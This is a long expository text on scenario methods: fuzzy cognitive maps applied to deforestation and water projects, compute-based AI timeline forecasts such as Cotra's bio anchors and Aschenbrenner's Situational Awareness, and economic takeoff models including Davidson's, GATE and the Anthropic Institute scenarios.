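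Now suppose enforcement works better, and its weight changes from −0.5 to −0.8. Deforestation settles at 0.54, only 12 per cent lower, although the weight is 60 per cent stronger. Enforcement also settles lower, at 0.32, because there is less deforestation to trigger it. A storyline in which a tougher law keeps increasing inspections and reducing clearing would not fit this map.

A modeller learns from this that the people who drew the map believe enforcement responds to deforestation. A simulation model that treats enforcement as a fixed input lacks that loop. But 0.54 is not a number of hectares or a percentage of the forest, and the six rounds are not six years. The map also provides no evidence that enforcement works, since somebody chose the weight.

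Comparisons between runs are more dependable than the values from any single run. If the weight on beef were 0.9 instead of 0.8, deforestation under better enforcement would settle at 0.61, almost the same as under weaker enforcement with the original weight. Better enforcement would still reduce deforestation by 12 per cent, because in this map a higher weight on beef raises both results in the same proportion.

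### Kok's map of the Amazon

Kok (2009), in *The potential of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for semi-quantitative scenario development*, tried the method on deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon. He drew the map himself from published research, without stakeholders. Its 12 concepts included roads, land speculation, exports and the expansion of farmland, which was his measure of deforestation. He left out logging and mining, slow processes such as soil degradation, and vague ones such as consumer behaviour.

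Kok chose the weights by sorting the arrows into strong, medium and weak, ranking them within each group and then giving them numbers. The arrow from exports to demand got the highest weight, 0.9, because he assumed that producers' ignorance of markets leaves a tenth of the demand unmet. Roads got 0.8 for opening up forest, because about a fifth of the land beside them is too steep, too wet or otherwise out of reach. The research on more intensive farming was ambiguous. Intensification lets farmers produce more on the same land, but it also raises land prices and attracts speculators. Kok set the weights so that these two effects cancel out.

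Kok then adjusted a few weights until the map settled, for example by halving the effect of rainfall to 0.2. He did this because he assumed that the real system was near equilibrium, so the map's settling is not evidence for that assumption. He calls the choice of weights "arguably one of the weakest points" of the approach.

He ran the map with several policies. The last one in the table combines limits on exports, roads and land speculation with more protected areas, and it weakens by a fifth each round.

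| Run | Exports settle at | Farmland expansion settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Current situation | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Limits on road building | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Limits on exports | 0 | 0.5 |
| All policies together, temporarily | −0.7 | −0.9 |

Kok was most interested in the combined run, because deforestation stays low after the policies have faded. He compares the Amazon to a ball in a cup. A single policy moves the ball up the side, while several at once push it over the edge into another cup, where it stays. He concludes that strong short-term measures could produce a lasting improvement.

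Kok's figures suggest a simpler explanation. In his map, exports keep whatever value they last had. The temporary policies push them down to −0.7, and no arrow brings them back up when the policies end. Without a squashing function, the settled values also change in proportion to drivers like exports. When the limits on exports lower them from 0.5 to 0, expansion falls by 0.9. At the same rate, exports of −0.7 would give an expansion of about −0.8, close to the −0.9 that Kok reports from rounded figures. Exports alone therefore account for nearly all of the lasting change, which persists because nothing in the map lets foreign buyers return. A map like this has no tipping point. Osoba and Kosko (2019), in *Causal Modeling with Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, describe non-linear behaviour as part of the method, but Kok had left out the function that produces it.

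Kok's comparison with other researchers' models was more useful. In a spatial model by William Laurance and colleagues, protecting parks slightly slows deforestation. In Kok's map, protection increases the expansion of farmland from 1.4 to 1.6. Less land is available, so farmers use what they have more intensively, land prices rise, and speculators clear more forest. The spatial model did not include this chain. Since Kok chose the weights by judgement, the map can't establish that speculation outweighs the direct benefit of a park, but it gives researchers something specific to investigate, such as what happened to land prices around existing parks.

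### Maps drawn by stakeholders

Kok wanted the people who write a storyline to draw its map as well. They could run it at the same meeting, see what their assumptions led to, and revise the storyline at the next one. This takes little time, so a project could go through more than the two rounds most assessments had managed. He even suggested dropping the full model where a project mainly uses it to illustrate the storylines.

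In *Linking stakeholders and modellers in scenario studies* (2010), Mathijs van Vliet, Kok and Tom Veldkamp proposed the maps as a tool for communication and learning. The main trial was SCENES, the European water project, which planned to use them in ten case studies. Kok's *Scenario development* (2011) shows maps from workshops in Spain, Ukraine, Hungary and Estonia, and from Manaus in Brazil. One list of concepts includes "awareness" alongside water quality, intensive agriculture and the gap between water demand and supply. A water-balance model would have no variable for awareness, though a storyline could easily depend on it.

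According to the first results, participants could draw maps without disrupting the rest of the workshop, and they said they understood the system better afterwards. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because the participants were judging their own understanding and the researchers were testing a method they had proposed. An independent test could ask participants to predict a policy's effect before and after running their map.

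The maps also gave modellers more structure to work with. Van Vliet, Kok and colleagues (2012), in *Structure in creativity*, observe that most workshop output has too little structure to link to a model, and that both the storylines and the model can lose credibility when the two are inconsistent. Kok's remedy was to rewrite the simulation model as a map too, so that people could compare it with the stakeholders' map arrow by arrow. If the stakeholders had drawn an arrow from unhappiness to abandoned farmland and the modellers had not, both groups would see the difference before they argued about results.

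Van Vliet, Flörke and colleagues, in *FCMs as a common base for linking participatory products and models*, started from maps that stakeholders had drawn in three Mediterranean case studies. Regional experts merged these into one stakeholder map at a workshop, and the researchers used both its arrows and its calculated output for comparison. The output matters because two maps with the same arrows can settle at quite different values. Merging the maps gives the experts a lot of influence, since they would have to decide, for example, whether an arrow drawn by only one of the three local groups belonged in a map for the whole region.

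### One map or several

Researchers can collect maps from groups or individuals. Vasslides and Jensen (2015) cite earlier findings that groups tend to converge on the majority view and that powerful people may dominate. MARBEFES's *Guidelines for FCM Interviews* (2025), written for a European project on marine biodiversity, uses individual interviews. Stakeholders draw the arrows themselves and score each from −5 to +5, starting with the relationships they consider most important. Dividing the scores by five converts them to Kosko's scale. The interviewer photographs the sheet and records the person's profession, so researchers can later compare groups such as fishers and officials.

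The usual next step is to average the weights, but this can produce a map that matches no participant's view. In the beef example, suppose half the participants give enforcement a weight of −0.8, while the other half give it 0 because they think inspectors take bribes. Deforestation settles at 0.54 on the first group's map and 0.80 on the second's. With the average weight of −0.4, it settles at 0.65, and the results no longer show the dispute over bribery. Running the groups' maps separately keeps it visible.

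Comparing the diagrams alone may not be enough to find such differences. *Mapping future changes in livelihood security and environmental sustainability* examined maps from small farmers in the Brazilian state of Pará, grouped by how they make a living. The groups' descriptions of the system differed only in details, and all included a strong trade-off between secure livelihoods and the environment. Yet the maps produced fundamentally different futures for the groups, which one average map for all the farmers would have hidden.

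### The choice of function

Some of a map's results come from the squashing function rather than from what the participants said. The table gives the value deforestation settles at in the beef example under three choices. The hyperbolic tangent is a squashing function that keeps values between −1 and 1.

| Function | Enforcement at −0.5 | Enforcement at −0.8 | Enforcement at −0.5, beef price at 0 |
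|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Logistic | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Better enforcement lowers deforestation in every row, by 12 per cent without a function, 9 per cent with the hyperbolic tangent and 7 per cent with the logistic function. More seriously, the last column shows that with the logistic function, deforestation settles at 0.43 when the beef price is zero, even though beef is the only cause of deforestation in the map. This happens because the logistic function turns a sum of zero into 0.5, so a concept with no active cause still gets a middling value. A stakeholder who saw that result might reasonably conclude that the method was broken.

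Modellers can run the map with more than one function and report only the results that hold under all of them. In this case they could report that better enforcement helps, but not by how much. They should also choose the functions before they see the results, or they may pick ones that suit the storyline.

### Time and units

A round has no fixed length. Ranchers can clear a field in one dry season, while a prosecution may take years, but the map moves both forward one step per round. Kok advises including only processes that work at about the same speed and entering slower ones, such as changes in rainfall, as fixed drivers. He also mentions delay factors. In the beef example, a longer delay before enforcement responds would not change the level at which deforestation settles, so the steady state would not show the delay's effect. But deforestation would stay at 0.80 for longer, and a good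 deal of the forest could disappear in that time.

To get around the mismatch in units, Kok suggests comparing relative changes, as he did with the Amazon models. If a policy halves deforestation in the map but barely affects it in the simulation, people can look for the arrow responsible without knowing how many hectares 0.62 stands for. But putting concepts on one scale hides how different they are. A weight of 0.5 from rainfall to harvests could in principle come from measurements, whereas nobody has a unit for the effect of awareness on policy.

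These limits make the maps poorly suited to forecasting. Makarenya et al. (2026) nevertheless recommend the maps for forecasting social and economic systems and claim that they make such forecasts more effective. Their evidence is an analysis of publications about the method. Comparing the outputs of maps drawn years ago with what later happened would provide stronger evidence.

A fuzzy cognitive map has no time or units, so it is better used as a guide to building a model that has both. In *Making Use of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps in Agent-Based Modeling*, Mehryar, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) worked with a farming community that was short of water and used a map of local knowledge as the basis for an agent-based model, which simulates the decisions of many individuals. The map informs the rules for those decisions, such as whether a farmer whose well is running dry drills deeper or gives up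 the land. The modellers still have to find out how deep the wells are and how fast the water table is falling.

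## Counting compute: from brain comparisons to Situational Awareness

AI forecasters usually count computation, or "compute", which they measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Unlike the concepts in a fuzzy cognitive map, compute has units, and it grows steadily enough for them to derive dates from it. Several AI stories of the 2020s base their timelines on it.

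The earliest forecasts compared computers with the brain. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, includes a short history of them in its own forecast, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each based a prediction on how many operations the brain performs per second. To take invented figures, suppose the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, an affordable computer performs 10^11, and computers double in speed every 18 months. Computers must then become 10,000 times faster to match the brain, which takes about 13 doublings, or 20 years. If the brain is ten times faster than assumed, computers catch up only five years later.

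The method therefore tolerates large errors about the brain, but its dates have still moved a lot. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both settled on the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks these predictions have held up well compared with what most people expected at the time, though Moravec's first date has passed and the later dates are still open. The comparison with the brain also left out learning, because a computer as fast as a brain does nothing useful until somebody trains it.

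### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the first steps of her method. She estimated how much computation the brain does, then how much it would take to train a neural network of that capacity with existing methods, and then allowed for better methods in future.

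Nobody knew how much computation training would take, so Cotra weighted several guesses, which she called "anchors". One was the total computation done by animal brains throughout evolution, about 10^45 FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. Other anchors depended on whether an AI had to learn to plan over seconds or over years.

Assigning a probability to each anchor gives a distribution of dates. In an invented example, a forecaster assigns a 30 per cent chance to the task needing 10^30 FLOP, 40 per cent to 10^34 and 30 per cent to 10^40. If developers can afford 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and ten times as much every two years, they reach the three levels in 2034, 2042 and 2054. The chance of success is then 30 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2042. If affordable compute grows tenfold every year instead, the three dates become 2027, 2031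 and 2037.

Better methods speed up this growth, and forecasters include them by calculating effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new training method reaches the same test score with a tenth of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. Forecasters count such gains in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten, so a threefold gain is about half an OOM. Because the two factors multiply, forecasters can add their OOMs.

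Cotra's median date was around 2050. Alexander calls that date no longer plausible in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) and traces most of the error to algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would grow by about 30 per cent a year. Data from the research group Epoch AI, which John Crox used in a 2025 review, put the growth at 200 per cent a year, or a factor of 3.0. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold, whereas Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold. Alexander puts the required increase in effective compute at about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant growth, that would take about 22 years at Cotra's rate and 12 at Epoch's.

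Her assumption came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and AlexNet's task was an easy one.

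The distribution of dates gave readers little warning of this. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra had entered the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the fall in computing prices as single values, though both were uncertain. Her model put the chance of dates as early as the median forecast of 2026 below 10 per cent.

Tom Davidson had meanwhile extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version, it gave a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Alexander notes that this matches current opinion among forecasters. That agreement is weak support, and the new date still depends on Cotra's original guess about how much compute is enough. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that this guess is the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got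 it seriously wrong. Alexander answers that the most plausible anchor, a human brain planning over hours or days, lies close to her average, so dropping the others barely changes the result. Nobody can check either claim until someone builds such a system.

### Aschenbrenner's count

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, compared successive AI models with each other instead of with the brain. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, and that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

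He made the count in the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. For physical compute, he used Epoch AI's estimates of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 in 2019 and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in 2023. He rounded the increase to between 3,000-fold and 10,000-fold, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
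| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | base model to chatbot | chatbot to agent |

"Unhobbling" is his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem step by step, using tools, or learning from people's ratings of its answers. He cites an Epoch survey in which such techniques improved results on many benchmarks by about as much as using 5 to 30 times more compute would. He leaves them out of the totals because he considers them hard to put on the same scale.

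The low total adds the low ends of the compute and algorithm ranges, and the high total adds the high ends. The resulting range, 3 to 6 OOMs, runs from a thousandfold increase to a millionfold one. The total reaches either end only if compute and algorithms are both at that end of their ranges. If the two were independent, and every value within each range equally likely, half of all outcomes would fall between 4 and 5 OOMs. They probably aren't independent, since a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which makes the extremes somewhat more likely.

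Aschenbrenner's best guess, a gain of 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in effective compute over about four years, is at the optimistic end of his own figures. He expects about 2 OOMs from algorithms, so the other 3 must come from physical compute. He calls an increase of 2 in physical compute "very likely" and one close to 3 only plausible. At his trend rates of half an OOM a year from each source, four years bring 4 OOMs. Counting from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, makes 5 easier to reach, but his headline forecast covers only about four years.

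He promises another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took at least 4.5 OOMs. Under the simple assumptions above, the chance of reaching 4.5 OOMs by the end of 2027 is one half.

### From orders of magnitude to school years

The forecast up to this point is arithmetic on estimates. Aschenbrenner then compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and infers that a similar jump could produce something like a PhD or an expert colleague. No equation connects the OOMs to these levels, so this step is the story part of the forecast, and the date of AGI depends on it.

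The figures in *Situational Awareness* show how loosely compute is connected to school stages. It treats the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or preschool to elementary school, as a simple increase in size of about 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or elementary school to high school, took 2.5 to 4 OOMs by its estimates, made up of 1.5 to 2 of physical compute and 1 to 2 of algorithmic progress. Five more OOMs would then add two and a half stages at 2 OOMs per stage, but little more than one at 4 OOMs per stage. Nobody knows how many OOMs the stage after high school will take, or whether it should be described as a stage of schooling at all.

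The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the graph in *Situational Awareness* that has effective compute on one axis and school levels on the other. In *AGI by 2027?*, he wrote that the double axis "presupposes its own conclusion", and that smart high-schoolers often do original work that GPT-4 could not do on its own. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly points out that few high-schoolers can write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but one can almost certainly trust them not to invent cases for a legal brief.

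Aschenbrenner concedes that the comparison is "difficult and flawed" but still finds it informative. His better evidence comes from tests. In 2021 the best models solved about 5 per cent of MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students. By mid-2022 they solved half, far more than professional forecasters had expected, and by 2024 over 90 per cent. These results are a good reason to take extrapolation seriously for exam questions, but a school test doesn't measure other skills an AI researcher needs, such as choosing what to work on and noticing months later that the choice was a mistake.

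Economists have found the same gap in GATE, a later Epoch AI model that includes equations for this step. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of the podcast Empiricrafting, Seth Benzell complained that the curve from effective compute to automated work was "not really particularly justified by anything". Aschenbrenner's version is easier to recognise as a judgement because he wrote it in words.

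### How much depends on algorithmic progress

Aschenbrenner adds up two inputs, and the less certain one, algorithmic efficiency, is the one that spoiled Cotra's forecast. His figure of half an order of magnitude a year comes from Epoch's studies of image recognition and language models. He acknowledges that the language estimate has wide error bars and that leading laboratories no longer publish their gains.

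Published improvements since GPT-4 in training methods, model design and data could amount to anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 OOMs a year, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they overlap. For example, a method that halves the data needed and another that halves the training steps may together save little more than either does alone.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gain in a year | Gain in four years |
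|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 1.3× | 3× (0.5 OOMs) |
| Low end of current estimates | 1.6× | 6× (0.8 OOMs) |
| Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 8× (0.9 OOMs) |
| Epoch's figure in Crox's review | 3.0× | 81× (1.9 OOMs) |
| High end of current estimates | 6.3× | 1,600× (3.2 OOMs) |

With 2 OOMs of physical compute, the four-year total is 2.8 OOMs at the low end of current estimates and 5.2 at the high end. The low total is a 600-fold increase, well short of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The high total is a 160,000-fold increase, which exceeds his best guess even though the number of chips is the same.

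### Double counting, diminishing returns and power

Unhobbling creates a double-counting problem. *Situational Awareness* lists longer context (letting a model take in more text at once) under unhobbling, but also calls it in effect a large gain in compute efficiency. The school levels mix the two as well. GPT-4 was graded as a finished chatbot, so some of the climb from preschool came from unhobbling, and the 4.5 to 6 OOMs alone produced less improvement than the labels suggest. Aschenbrenner can answer that he left unhobbling out of the sum and expects it to continue. That answers the objection to the sum, but the promised jump then depends partly on something he could not quantify.

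Aschenbrenner himself raised the problem of diminishing returns. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Common Crawl, a large copy of the internet, contains only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Repeating text helps for a while, but the benefit is close to nil after about 16 repetitions. Aschenbrenner responded by comparing training to skimming, whereas a student works through a hard textbook slowly, tries problems and learns from mistakes. Methods that imitate the student could get more from the same text. He thought the laboratories would probably manage this, but allowed "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

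On algorithms, he replies that discoveries get harder but spending on research also rises. That balance can last only while spending keeps growing, and he expects the growth to slow. After the early 2030s, he writes, companies will have reached the limit of what they can spend, chips will be fully specialised for AI, and most of the available talent will be working on it. If AGI has not arrived by then, it may be a long way off.

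Electricity is the main physical limit in a later chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. Aschenbrenner measures clusters, groups of chips that train one model, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes that each needs one kilowatt. He projects that the largest cluster will grow tenfold every two years, from a million H100s and 1 gigawatt in about 2026 to 100 million and 100 gigawatts in about 2030. Running that cluster all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, a fifth of US electricity production. He argues that there is enough natural gas to power it. The shale around Pennsylvania already produces enough for about 150 gigawatts, and 1,200 new wells would supply the cluster. Building the turbines would be harder, and he puts the cost of the power plants at about $100 billion. His argument is stronger on fuel than on permits and power lines, which he treats as obstacles that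 the country could remove if it chose to.

### The record in late 2026

Epoch's growth rate of 10.7-fold a year is 1.03 OOMs, almost exactly the 1 OOM a year that Aschenbrenner assumed. But he took his rates from Epoch, and much of the data in Crox's review predates June 2024, so only the later data test the forecast.

His forecast for the largest cluster in 2026 is close to reality. In mid-2025 the biggest known training jobs used 100,000 to 150,000 chips, while his trend line implied about 300,000. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating site as of September 2026, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. That is enough power for roughly the equivalent of a million H100s. But his OOM count depends on how much compute was used to train a single model, which can't be determined from a site's capacity.

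World totals are harder to compare. Aschenbrenner expected companies to ship tens of millions of H100-equivalents in 2026 alone, while in May of that year Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's total at around 20 million, including chips from earlier years. Epoch expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares of this compute to grow rapidly for a few years, after which further scaling would need "an economic transformation". Aschenbrenner gave a similar warning about the 2030s.

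AI revenue fell behind Aschenbrenner's extrapolation, which he called very naive, that a big technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. *How did Leo do?* (2026), a scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted this as his clearest miss, since the best figure in March was $60 billion. The AI model Claude graded the predictions, so the verdicts need checking, and one reader replied that an error of less than a factor of two was not bad. In September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI was approaching $70 billion in annual recurring revenue (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). At Aschenbrenner's doubling time of six months, $70 billion in late September would become $100 billion around the end of the year, about six months later than he projected.

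Some of his forecasts about capability came true. He expected models to overtake experts on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, within a generation or two, and they did. He also predicted that a small amount of further training would teach models to think for much longer before answering. Models that do this began to appear within months, and Astral Codex Ten links them to a sharp acceleration in the growth of time horizons around 2024. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours or more at a 50% success rate. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

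Aschenbrenner also predicted that machines would "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026. They do so on exam questions, but they fail half of all two-day tasks, and an employer would not keep a graduate who did that. He named no measure, so no one can settle whether he was right.

Aschenbrenner's later predictions can't be judged yet. He expected AGI by the end of 2027, some form of government AGI project in 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence by the end of the decade. In October 2026, people still set the direction of research at the leading laboratories, but the AGI deadline was more than a year away. If effective compute grows by as many orders of magnitude as he projected by then, but AI still can't do the work of an AI researcher, his mistake will have been in how he matched compute to levels of schooling.

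## Takeoff and growth models that produce AI scenarios

Aschenbrenner counted compute and described the resulting AI capabilities in terms of school years. Some economists and AI researchers use equations instead. Their models use compute to estimate the share of human work that AI can do, use that share to estimate economic output, and reinvest part of the output in compute. Running the equations year by year produces a dated trajectory that a writer can narrate.

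### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model combines Cotra's method of estimating how much compute AI will need with economists' models of automation. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures takeoff mainly as the time between AI that could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, so an hour of a surgeon's judgement counts for more than an hour of a clerk's. He includes the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber deciding how to fix a leak, but not the physical work itself. A task counts as automatable once firms could profitably hand it to AI after less than a year of adjustment and there are enough computers to replace everyone who does it.

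Each step of the calculation, as *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* outlines it, runs as follows.

1. Investment and the price of computing determine the size of the biggest training run.
2. The effective compute in that run determines the share of tasks AI can do.
3. People, machines and AI produce goods and services, hardware research and software research.
4. The research makes chips and algorithms more efficient, and the extra output pays for more investment. The next training run is larger, so AI can do more of the work.

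Investment also speeds up at some point, when people "wake up" to what AI could earn.

The same type of equation, a CES production function, governs all three kinds of production. Davidson's versions have more inputs, but with only two, x and y, it reads:

output = T × [w·x^r + (1 − w)·y^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

T is the general level of technology and w is the weight of x. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other.

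The length of takeoff depends on a simpler piece of arithmetic. Suppose AI that can do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do a fifth of them. That is a gap of 4 OOMs, and at 1 OOM a year takeoff lasts four years. If AI's help with research makes each OOM take 30 per cent less time than the one before, takeoff lasts about two and a half years. Doubling the gap to 8 OOMs would then add only about seven months, whereas without the help it would add four years. (All these figures are illustrative.)

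Running the model many times with randomly drawn inputs gave a median date of 2045 for AGI and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, if AGI arrives before 2100. The date is very sensitive to how fast compute and algorithms improve, as Crox's revised date of 2030 showed. Takeoff depends more on the compute gap between partial and full automation, which nobody can measure until AI has crossed it. Davidson points out that for a given compute requirement for AGI, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because the weaker systems that could have helped with research also arrive later.

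Davidson supplies some of the narrative himself, taking 5 per cent growth in world output as a sign that "crazy stuff is happening" and 20 per cent as a pace at which people struggle to keep up. Under a definition he borrows from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, takeoff is slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. The label "slow" can mislead, because a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be unlike anything in economic history.

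A writer would still have to supply much of the story. The trajectory gives a date for automating a fifth of cognitive work, but it does not identify the people who lose their jobs first. Davidson also considers his framework more reliable on what AI can do than on its effect on the world. His figures for economic impact do not allow for delays such as those from regulation, which could keep capable AI out of the economy for decades.

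### How unautomated work holds back growth

Suppose AI can do half of an economy's work, measured by pay, and only people can do the other half. Let x be the amount of work in AI's half and y the amount in the people's half, with both starting at 1. At σ = 0.5 the equation simplifies to:

output = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/y)

Output also starts at 1. The table shows what happens when AI multiplies its half of the work and the other half stays the same.

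| Work in AI's half | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit | No limit |

When σ is below 1, the work that AI can't do sets a ceiling on output. For example, a house still needs builders even if the architectural drawings are free. In Davidson's own model, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold when machines and technology are held fixed.

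The limit is higher if people can change jobs. If everyone whose work AI has taken over moves to the other half, y doubles and the limit becomes 4. More generally, if AI automates a share s of the work and all the displaced workers move, the limit is 1/(1 − s)². The limit is 100 when AI has automated 90 per cent of the work and 10,000 at 99 per cent, so automating the last few tasks raises it more than automating all the earlier ones.

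Growth can be fast at first even if the ceiling on output is low. If AI's half doubles every year while the other half stands still, output at σ = 0.5 grows by 33 per cent in the first year, then by 20, 11, 6 and 3 per cent. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that rapid automation could bring a short surge even if bottlenecks remain. A reviewer of an earlier report by Davidson, quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, argues that overall growth eventually falls towards zero if productivity doubles every year in one product and never improves in another.

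Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the example of software, which makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy. Under the formula above, free and unlimited software would raise output by only about 2 per cent, or 4 per cent if all the programmers found equally useful work elsewhere.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a larger model of the same kind. Epoch AI calls it an integrated assessment model, the term climate researchers use. It has three linked parts. The first converts investment in chips and research into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The third is a standard growth model, which calculates output and how much of it is reinvested in AI.

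In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a collection of published forecasts, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) reports that investment in computing may exceed 10 per cent of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. He also quotes a forecast that world output will grow by 12 per cent a year when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks, as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their 20th-century peak.

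According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 per cent under the model's default settings when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. The lower figure of 12 per cent, for a later stage, presumably comes from less favourable settings.

Growth depends on how fast automation advances as well as on how far it has gone. In the simple formula, if σ is 0.5, AI work is unlimited and displaced workers move to other tasks, raising the automated share of tasks from 30 to 40 per cent increases output by 36 per cent. Growth is therefore 36 per cent if the change takes one year and about 11 per cent a year if it takes three.

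Automation is fast in GATE partly because a "social planner" makes the investment decisions. This imaginary decision-maker knows how AI will develop and chooses investment to give people the most consumption over time. According to Cunningham, the best investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output. Actual investment was far lower. The figure is what such a planner would spend if the rest of the model were right, which is a poor guide to what companies and their lenders will do. Epoch offers an optional setting in which investors are unsure about AI, and expects it to produce slower investment and automation.

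Economists have objected to other parts of GATE. Benzell's complaint about the curve from effective compute to automated work concerns the second part. The third part uses a simple account of what people want to buy. The economist Ben Jones, in another review quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, points to farming, which is already highly automated. Farming now makes up only a small share of rich economies because people spent most of the savings on other things. GATE's list of tasks is also fixed, so no new kinds of work appear as AI takes over the old ones. Epoch acknowledges both simplifications.

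Ege Erdil, whom Cunningham cites as the paper's first author, did not treat the model's output as his own forecast. Cunningham quotes him as saying that the model gives 30 per cent growth with some reasonable settings, but that he expected such growth to take more than ten years.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

In September 2026, the institute of the AI company Anthropic published a model that takes AI progress as an input from the user instead of calculating it from compute. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers the US economy up to the start of 2030. It defines each scenario mainly by the five inputs in the upper part of this table. Two more inputs set how easily displaced workers find other jobs.

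| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people actually use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
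| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

"Cognitive workers" here means people in management, professional, sales and office jobs, which make up about 62 per cent of US employment. In the extreme scenario their wages are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI. Wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34 per cent higher because labour there has become relatively scarce.

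A short formula gives the approximate gain in productivity:

gain ≈ labour's share of income × tasks within reach × use × gain per task

For the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent. (The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, a 57 per cent gain.) GDP rises by much more than 3 per cent because firms add machines, mostly computers, to do the automated work. The country's capital stock grows by 14 per cent.

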